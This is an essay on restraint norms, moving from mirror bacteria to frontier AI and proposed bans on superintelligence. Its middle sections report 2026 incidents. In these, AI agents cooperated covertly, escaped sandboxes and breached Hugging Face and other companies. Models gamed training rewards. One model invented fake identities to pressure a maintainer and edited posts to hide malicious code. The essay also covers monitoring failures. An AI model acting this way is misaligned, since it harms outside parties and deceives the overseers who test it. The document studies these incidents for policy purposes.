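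A norm against making mirror bacteria avoids part of the difficulty with the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the same bacterium may be allowed or banned depending on its owner's purpose. A complete mirror genome has few uses other than making a mirror organism, so an inspector who found one would not need to determine its owner's intent. Earlier work is harder to judge, because the same experiment might help develop a drug or build a mirror cell.

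Some scientists think the line is drawn too late. Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an international expert group, warned at the end of 2025 that permitted research might inadvertently make mirror life easier to create. Participants in a National Academies workshop also weighed the benefits and risks of mirror molecules and cells in terms of a "slippery slope", according to the Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

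Others worry that restrictions will spread to useful research. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fears about a distant mirror cell should not halt research on such molecules. Hardly anyone openly defends building the cell itself, and the original call would not restrict most research on the molecules, so the dispute is largely about how many earlier steps to restrict.

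### From scientists to governments

The norm spread quickly among experts. Meetings at Asilomar in California and the Institut Pasteur in Paris brought support from hundreds of scientists, ethicists, security specialists and policymakers, though the Carnegie Endowment wrote in October 2025 that policy commitments had not yet been secured. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers have since concluded that creating mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* quotes them and describes an international panel that is now drafting recommendations.

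The panel's four leaders include the president of the European Research Council, a major funder, and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. Both serve as individuals and do not commit their institutions. Two of the four also signed the 2024 call, and one of the call's signatories co-wrote the strategy by Kalra and colleagues, so some of this apparent spread comes from the same people speaking through new organisations.

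The United States went further on 20 July 2026, when it prohibited federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Universities depend on these grants for many projects, so they have a strong reason to monitor their own staff.

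The policy's main gap is private funding. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would require further legislation. Institutions that take federal funds must report dangerous work even when others fund it, but a company with no federal funding faces only strong encouragement to follow similar procedures and the risk of losing future grants and contracts. The policy also names the creation of organisms but does not list the mirror genes and proteins that Adamala and colleagues wanted to restrict, though it covers research with a "substantial risk" of a forbidden result, which might include some of the later steps.

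Kalra and colleagues want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. This promise would be unusually easy to keep, because building mirror bacteria would not protect anyone from those built by another country. They also urge early cooperation with China, since an agreement only among allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

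### Why restraint was possible so early

James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that making a mirror bacterium would cost an estimated figure of roughly $500 million to $1 billion. Very few organisations can spend that much on basic biology, so refusals by a handful of them could stop most attempts. The European Union, the United States and China have all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, but Ireland reports that no group is known to be working on one now.

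Embryo editing costs much less than making mirror bacteria would, and He Jiankui did it with a small team. Withholding public funding restrains it less, because the new embryo-editing companies rely on private investors.

Developers would also give up little profit by not making mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues note that a mirror bacterium might help make mirror drugs, but chemists can make these in other ways. In the terms used for blinding lasers, the permitted uses are worth little (P is small) and the cost of development (C) is enormous, so a developer has little reason to continue even without a ban.

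The expected harm also gives everyone a selfish reason not to make mirror bacteria. A state that develops nerve gas can hope to expose only its enemies, but the makers of a mirror bacterium would endanger their own families and crops. This deters only people who believe the warning. Kalra and colleagues list three kinds of people who might go ahead: those who reject the science, those who think they can control the risk, and those who think they could control the organism as a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans mirror bacteria as weapons, but it doesn't ban making them for genuinely civilian purposes.

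### Whether strong demand has tested either norm

Some demand for heritable editing has tested the norm against it. He Jiankui found willing couples within months, discussed opening a clinic with a New York fertility doctor, and had a consultant lining up investors. The norm didn't stop him, but nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. This may be partly because most parents have little need for editing, since clinics can already screen IVF embryos and implant ones without a known disease mutation. Demand would be far greater if editing could reliably make children healthier or cleverer than their parents, but nobody can offer that yet.

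The norm on mirror bacteria has faced no such test. Scientists have renounced something they could not make for at least another decade, much as the delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned gas shells that no army possessed. The biologists gave up more, since some of them abandoned real projects. But the norm is not depriving any company of sales or any patient of a cure. According to Ireland, the UN advisers expect further progress to make mirror life cheaper and easier to create, which would let more people try.

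## Frontier AI: harm that can arise before anyone deliberately uses a model

Mirror bacteria would be dangerous as soon as someone made them, whatever the maker intended. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, may share part of this problem, because a model begins to act while its developers are still training it. In the summer of 2026, models broke into outsiders' computers or tried to deceive the people running them while companies and a government institute were only training or testing them.

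### From training to release

A model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that determine how a program responds to its input. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. At this stage it only predicts text, so it can do little harm by itself.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program, and grading software rewards it for success. This strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, including cheating. The model now runs commands and opens files, usually in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain its actions. Testers also run it in sandboxes to find out what it can do. To measure its full ability at something dangerous, such as breaking into a network, they often switch off the safeguards that customers would encounter.

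A developer's own staff use a model before releasing it to customers, a practice researchers call internal deployment. They can use it to write the company's software and to help build the next model. Some research models are never released to customers.

Flaws that appear late in this sequence may start early. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, undid three days of training in February after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10 per cent of them. It also deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside companies' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Anthropic's commercial models did not go nearly as far in the simulated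 cyberattacks, which suggests that training on flawed tasks caused the difference.

### Dangers that involve no customer

Some dangers from an AI model can arise before it has any customers. The more familiar danger is misuse, where a customer might ask a model to help with a cyberattack or a poison. That customer has chosen to do harm, so a use norm can condemn him, and the company can refuse the request or close his account.

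One is that the model acts against its developers' wishes, as several did in 2026.

Another is theft of the model's weights, which lets the thief run the model without the developer's safeguards. A use norm would condemn whatever the thief then did with the model, but by then the developer could no longer get it back. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that one of its models was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

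AI could also speed up AI research out of public sight. Suppose a company releases each model six months after its staff start using it, and the models let those staff do three times as much research per month as before. The lag, measured at the old pace of research, is then

6 × 3 = 18 months

By that measure, the public would be a year and a half behind the company, although the delay before release had not changed. The figures are invented, but they show how officials could lose track of the technology even if no one hid more than before. A flaw in one model might also pass to the next before any outsider had examined either.

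### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during this training AI agents, models carrying out long tasks on their own, began without permission to leave each other messages and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its cybersecurity tests.

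The agents got out again. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to the test. They obtained some private data there, and later took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. No human had told them to do any of this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents refused to join in, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

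OpenAI noticed the breach on 19 July and says it did not affect customers' data. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models while it improved security. It also admits that the test lacked protections that its public products have. In later experiments, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

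Ordinary precautions might therefore have prevented most of the damage. But companies build them mainly for customers and can easily leave them off a model that no customer will use.

OpenAI later disclosed six more incidents in the first reports under a new disclosure scheme (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). It then disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

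### Four Claude incidents

The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its records, and it found four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and the instructions said there was no internet access. Someone had left the connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment.

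In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

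Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote. In one experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

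### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was asking models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had allowed them internet access on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in the remaining run.

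In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had said that in its own four incidents Claude never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. It could not say that here, since one agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge.

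Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the safeguards included with generally released Claude models. The institute accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told it not to deceive people online. But the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

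In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for the institute to test whether Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still went on attacking in every run they observed, although when asked directly it generally said that an attack would harm a real person. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

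The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Whenever the researchers found a plainly invalid reason, it supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning", which explains the pattern better than honest mistakes would, since honest mistakes should sometimes have supported stopping.

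The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six did so in 8 per cent or fewer, and two never did. However, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was shown were fabricated, so it may behave differently when the results look real.

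Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. They may have improved, or they may only have become better at recognising tests. The experiments cover only cybersecurity and rely on what models write about their own reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their actions.

### Harms that have occurred and harms that people fear

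The harms in these tests were intrusions into several companies' systems, the copying of private data and the deletion of some records. A programmer also faced a pressure campaign from fictitious people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that its own incident caused no real-world harm, which is fair if harm means damage to systems or data. The institute had warned in August that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

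These incidents show that a model can attack outsiders when nobody intends it to, and that a company may take weeks or months to notice. The larger harms are still hypothetical. None of the incidents is known to have injured anyone, and in none did a thief take a model's weights or an agent permanently escape its developers' control. The agents were trying to finish their tasks, and Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had goals of their own. The incidents also don't show that AI has secretly sped up research to a dangerous degree.

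### When running a model counts as using it

Norms against use depend on people being able to tell use from development. That is fairly easy with a bomb, which does nothing until someone sets it off, and a test on an empty range looks quite different from an attack on a city. It is harder with an AI model, because a model under test runs commands and writes messages just as it would for a customer, and the difference lies in who gave it the task and why.

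In the British test, someone deliberately ran Mythos 5 and told it to break into a simulated network, but nobody chose the attack on the maintainer. The test was deliberate use in one sense and an accident of development in another. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was also an accident of development, but the wind determined where the spores went, whereas the model selected its target.

Internal deployment makes it even harder to distinguish using a model from developing one. When a company's engineers have a model write code for its successor, they are using one model to develop another.

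A norm against use that covered only making a model available to customers would not have applied to any of the 2026 incidents described here. If every run of a model counted as use, a strict ban would also stop development, because reinforcement learning consists of running a model on tasks repeatedly. Proposals to forbid the development of superintelligence outright avoid this problem, but they need a definition of when development starts.

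Companies have mostly responded with rules about the conditions for running a model. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Anthropic asks outside testers to check that sandboxes are sealed, tell the model what is out of bounds, and confirm that it can solve the task. Like laboratory safety codes, these rules govern how development is done without making it unacceptable. They do little about research that speeds up in private.

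### The case for worrying about customers instead

A sceptic could accept all this evidence and still think that the main danger comes from release and misuse. The 2026 tests told models to hack, removed their safeguards and often gave them nearly impossible tasks. Few customers would encounter that combination. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and the British institute saw no clear sign of it outside testing.

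Poor supervision also explains much of what went wrong. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the incidents had different causes but one common failure: "they weren't being monitored". If he is right, competent testers can mostly fix the problem without any new norm. Misuse is harder to fix because criminals will look for ways around the monitoring. Any released model can reach many people, and OpenAI expects freely downloadable models to match its agents' abilities soon.

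It is also unclear whether more capable models misbehave more. In a separate analysis of cheating in cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes cheated, but the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. It thinks training methods matter a lot, so developers could bring the rate down.

This view is persuasive about the harm so far, which was modest and largely avoidable, but less so about future harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5 and two other models gave up an attack, the main reason they wrote down was a practical obstacle, not that the attack was wrong. More capable models would meet fewer obstacles. Controls on customers also don't address theft before release or research that accelerates inside a company. Testers switch off safeguards to learn what a malicious customer could do, so even a government that cares only about misuse needs these tests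 and has to accept some of the risk that comes with them.

### Where the law applies

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market. Article 2 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company markets it or puts it into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Some lawyers argue that, because of the exemption, the Act does not cover such tests.

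The Commission can point to parts of the Act in response. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and these tests reached the real world. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The companies could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI also has an unusually good claim to the exemption for its internal model, which did most of the damage, because the company never planned to sell it.

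American state laws apply earlier. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

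SB 53 requires every developer it covers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but it defines the term narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI may have had no duty under this law to report it.

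New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both states therefore place duties on companies before they have sold anything, but neither law forbids training a model, however powerful it might become.

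## Bills and draft treaties that would ban building superintelligence

The California and New York laws regulate how companies build powerful AI but let them build it. Five texts written since 2023 propose banning the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. One is a public statement, two are bills, and two are draft treaties that no government has adopted. All five target development, so a company could violate such a ban without releasing a product.

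### What the five texts would forbid

The shortest of these proposals is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and until the public strongly supports it. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, as calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He says it only asks for adequate safety measures. This slightly understates the statement, because the requirement for public support would let the public reject a system that every scientist considered safe.

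Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much harsher measure on 23 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes that no person or entity may develop or deploy superintelligence. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

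The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until the agency had written its rules, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). After the pause, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

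In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The word "operation" is useful because, without it, a company that ran a system only for its own staff might argue that it had never deployed the system. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would also restrict the precursors to superintelligence (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*).

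Parliament had scheduled the second reading, normally an MP's first chance to debate a bill in full, for 13 November. The debate probably did not happen, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes the debate that Lake, another MP, was due to open six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. That would be normal for a private member's bill. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time.

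The two draft treaties are more detailed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use to build an AI system. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a much longer draft in November 2025.

| Text | What it forbids | Who would enforce it | When the ban ends |
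|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft treaty | Developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI above a computing limit | Member states, and later a new international agency | When the agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely |
| Statement (2025) | Developing superintelligence | The text names nobody | After scientific consensus and public support |
| 2025 draft treaty | Developing or deploying superintelligence, large training runs and some research | A coalition led by the United States and China | No fixed date |
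| UK bill (2026) | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | The British state, with new monitoring and control powers | No date in its statement of purpose, which is to "achieve and maintain" prevention |
| US bill (2026) | Developing or deploying superintelligence | A new federal agency | Never |

### The 2023 limit on computing

Both treaties measure computing by the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. Under Miotti's draft, states would regulate anyone who developed or used a system trained with more than 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and would ban all systems above 10<sup>24</sup>, whether civilian or military. Member states would review the limits at least once a year, because better methods would make a given amount of computing more dangerous.

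The 2023 draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name, however little computing power they need. It is the only one of the five that explicitly bans possession, much as the Biological Weapons Convention does. Read literally, it would require companies to stop training models above the limit and to delete or switch off existing ones.

The draft left enforcement vague. States would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council and negotiate later about an agency to check compliance. The treaty could take effect after only two countries had ratified it, so it might not bind anyone building advanced AI.

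### Limits on training in the 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues kept the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations but added far more enforcement measures. Training below 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need no permission. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would have to submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list. Training above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal, with specific exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

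The upper limit is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computing as the limit allows, and California's SB 53 applies only above a hundred times the limit. Companies could keep running the models they already had, which is the main difference from the 2023 draft. They could also train those models further, but only using up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so nobody could get around the ban by endlessly improving an old model.

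The limits are on computing because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit abilities directly. Computing is a poor substitute, but a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check it.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the computers are. The draft would therefore give members 120 days to find every group of specialised AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, move the chips into declared buildings and register them. The H100 is widely used, but 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many.

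The choice of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s together perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. To reach the lower threshold they would need

10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 630,000 seconds

Reaching the lower threshold would take just over a week, so someone with an undeclared set of chips could break the monitoring rule fairly easily. Training a forbidden model would take them about two years, because the upper threshold is a hundred times higher.

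Inspectors would monitor chip use in the declared buildings through cameras, power readings and visits. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell whether the chips were being used within the rules, the owner would have to turn them off.

New chips would be easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to print them. Spies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be very difficult.

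Outsiders can usually detect the use of a weapon more easily than its development. With AI, however, Scher and colleagues expect it to be much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that nobody is misusing an old one. A large training run needs thousands of chips in expensive buildings, but a finished model can do dangerous work while looking like any other program, so inspectors would have to examine what it was doing.

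This is a strong reason to act at the development stage, but it weakens as models improve. In August 2025 the drafters thought existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could mostly leave them alone. Companies now use their models to help build the next ones. A treaty adopted today would probably also have to restrict some uses of existing models, which the drafters had hoped to avoid.

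### Banning research as well

Computing limits alone would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for a little over four years, the reduction would be

3<sup>4.2</sup> ≈ 100

A developer could then use 10<sup>22</sup> operations to do what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today, and could finish in a week on 16 hidden chips. The monitoring would still work as designed but would no longer prevent much.

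The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. It goes further than the Biological Weapons Convention, which does not mention research. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not make general systems more capable.

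Satellites can't photograph research, so to enforce the treaty governments would interview researchers, keep track of their jobs, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The draft's commentary suggests that making the work socially unacceptable would have a large effect, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

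This is the most intrusive part of the plan, and the drafters say they dislike it. They cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent because it made information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even in private industry. But that law protected the secrets of a government that was building the bomb, and did not try to stop the whole world from learning how to build one.

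### What the draft takes from the NPT

The preamble follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in warning of a catastrophe and promising access to the technology's safe benefits. Scher and colleagues also adopt the bargain behind nuclear inspections. A country without nuclear weapons may run reactors if it lets inspectors in, and the draft would similarly let a country keep its AI chips if it accepted monitoring. Members would hold a review conference every three years, compared with every five under the NPT.

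Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily join a treaty alongside China. The drafters again look to the NPT for a solution. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the NPT's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

Unlike the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons, the draft lets no state keep superintelligence. But it gives the United States and China a special position as the first members of the council that runs the agreement, each with a veto over its decisions. The council must also agree unanimously before inspectors make a surprise visit to a suspected site, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The drafters expect each to keep watching the other through its own intelligence services.

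Leaving the draft treaty would be harder than leaving the NPT, which North Korea left before it tested a nuclear bomb. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could attack the project, whether or not that country had joined. The draft says they should normally try sanctions first, but it permits them to sabotage the project by hacking or to launch military strikes on data centres, and members would promise not to retaliate. As precedents, the drafters cite the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in 2025. Such strikes can slow a programme, but the strikes on Iran also gave it a grievance to use against its accusers at the 2026 NPT conference.

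### Whether today's models would already be illegal

The American bill, from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Cappelletti gives the test as "exceeds", without "match". The difference matters because researchers usually call a system that only equals people artificial general intelligence, and most of them expect it to come before superintelligence.

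Under a loose definition, companies were already selling superintelligence in late 2026. Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Probably no one could score as high from their own knowledge.

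But the same generation of models makes mistakes that a sensible adult would avoid, such as Mythos 5's belief, for flimsy reasons, that a real programmer was simulated. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether strong mathematics outweighs bad judgement, and the sponsors' summary sets no limit on how many weaknesses a system may have and still count as matching people.

The law also does not specify which people a model must outperform to count as superintelligent. Suppose a model takes 20 professional tests and beats the average adult on 19, the average practitioner on 12, and the best practitioner in the world on 3. These figures are invented, but real results often have this pattern. The model is clearly superintelligent if the standard is the average adult, clearly not if it is the best practitioner, and debatable if it is the average practitioner.

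The sponsors presumably did not intend to outlaw every AI system on sale. They want a temporary pause on advanced AI, followed by federal approval for individual systems, and that plan would make little sense if every advanced system were already illegal. A court might therefore read the definition narrowly, but a developer who risked 20 years in prison would want to know which systems were banned before starting work.

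The second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This is closer to what people fear, but "undermining" is broad. Davies notes that AI agents have already breached government systems in Australia and the United States. Those breaches were far from disempowering humanity, but a determined prosecutor might call them undermining.

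British campaign group ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal that Sobel supports, defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This definition excludes a highly capable system that always obeys its owner, so it suits people who worry about losing control of AI more than those who worry about what the owner might do with it.

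All these definitions depend on what a finished system can do, which makes a ban on development hard to apply. Developers may learn that they have built a banned system only by testing it, and by then they have committed the offence and the danger already exists. The ban on mirror bacteria is easier to apply because a complete mirror genome is an unmistakable warning before anyone has made a living cell.

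The 2025 draft treaty has the same problem, since it defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction, and nobody could safely test for that. Scher and colleagues' draft avoids the test by presuming that anyone who breaks the computing limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to count operations. As a result, the treaty would treat a large but harmless model as forbidden unless officials had approved it, and might miss a dangerous model that needed little computing. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI that used far fewer chips could defeat the plan.

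### Britain's refusal

The British government told reporters in September that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They also wanted him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

Ministers had already given some of their reasons. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, said people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). She also said advanced AI might help with healthcare and the climate. In a debate three days later, after Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium, the minister told peers that Britain's resilience and strategic advantage depended on "our being competitive in an AI-enabled world", Hansard records.

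The first reason is fair with regard to the definition. Doubt that superintelligence is achievable is a weaker objection, because banning something impossible would do little harm if the law banned only that. The government doesn't dismiss the danger. In December 2025 another minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

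Sobel replies that superintelligence threatens national security and that delaying international talks makes people more likely to lose control of AI. The government may do part of what he wants. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. But in October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that it was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

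### Banning jet engines in 1920

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on the methods behind today's AI models, has compared a ban on building superintelligence to a ban on jet engines in 1920. Nobody had built a working jet engine then, so nobody knew how one might fail or what would make it safe. Engineers learned that by building and testing them. A ban in 1920 would have prevented few accidents and might have deprived the world of cheap air travel.

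The comparison shows how hard it is to write safety rules for an unknown machine. The Statement calls for a scientific consensus, but scientists may struggle to reach one about a system they are not allowed to build. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments wait until safety research is a strong field with many years of success, but they leave the details open. LeCun's objection applies most strongly to the American bill, which would keep its ban even if the safety problem were solved.

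The comparison is weaker when it comes to the consequences of failure. When an early jet crashed, it killed the people on board, and others could improve the next one. Supporters of a ban fear an accident that leaves nobody able to try again. Some of the people building the technology share part of that fear. The draft treaty quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

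The date of 1920 may also be too early. By the end of 2026, companies had models that broke into strangers' computers during tests, so developers already have worrying behavior to study. Nobody knows, though, how far the technology is from superintelligence.

### The benefits and the inspectors

A ban would also delay things people want. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful abilities and would hurt industry and financial markets, but they say existing models could keep running and specialised AI could keep improving. Several signatories of the Statement say they want AI tools for medicine and science, but not if getting them means building a superintelligence.

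That reply understates the loss. If governments had adopted the draft when it appeared in November 2025, nobody could have trained the leading models of 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis might still be unproved. OpenAI's agents would not have broken into Hugging Face either. Whether adopting it would have been worthwhile depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts' estimates of that differ very widely.

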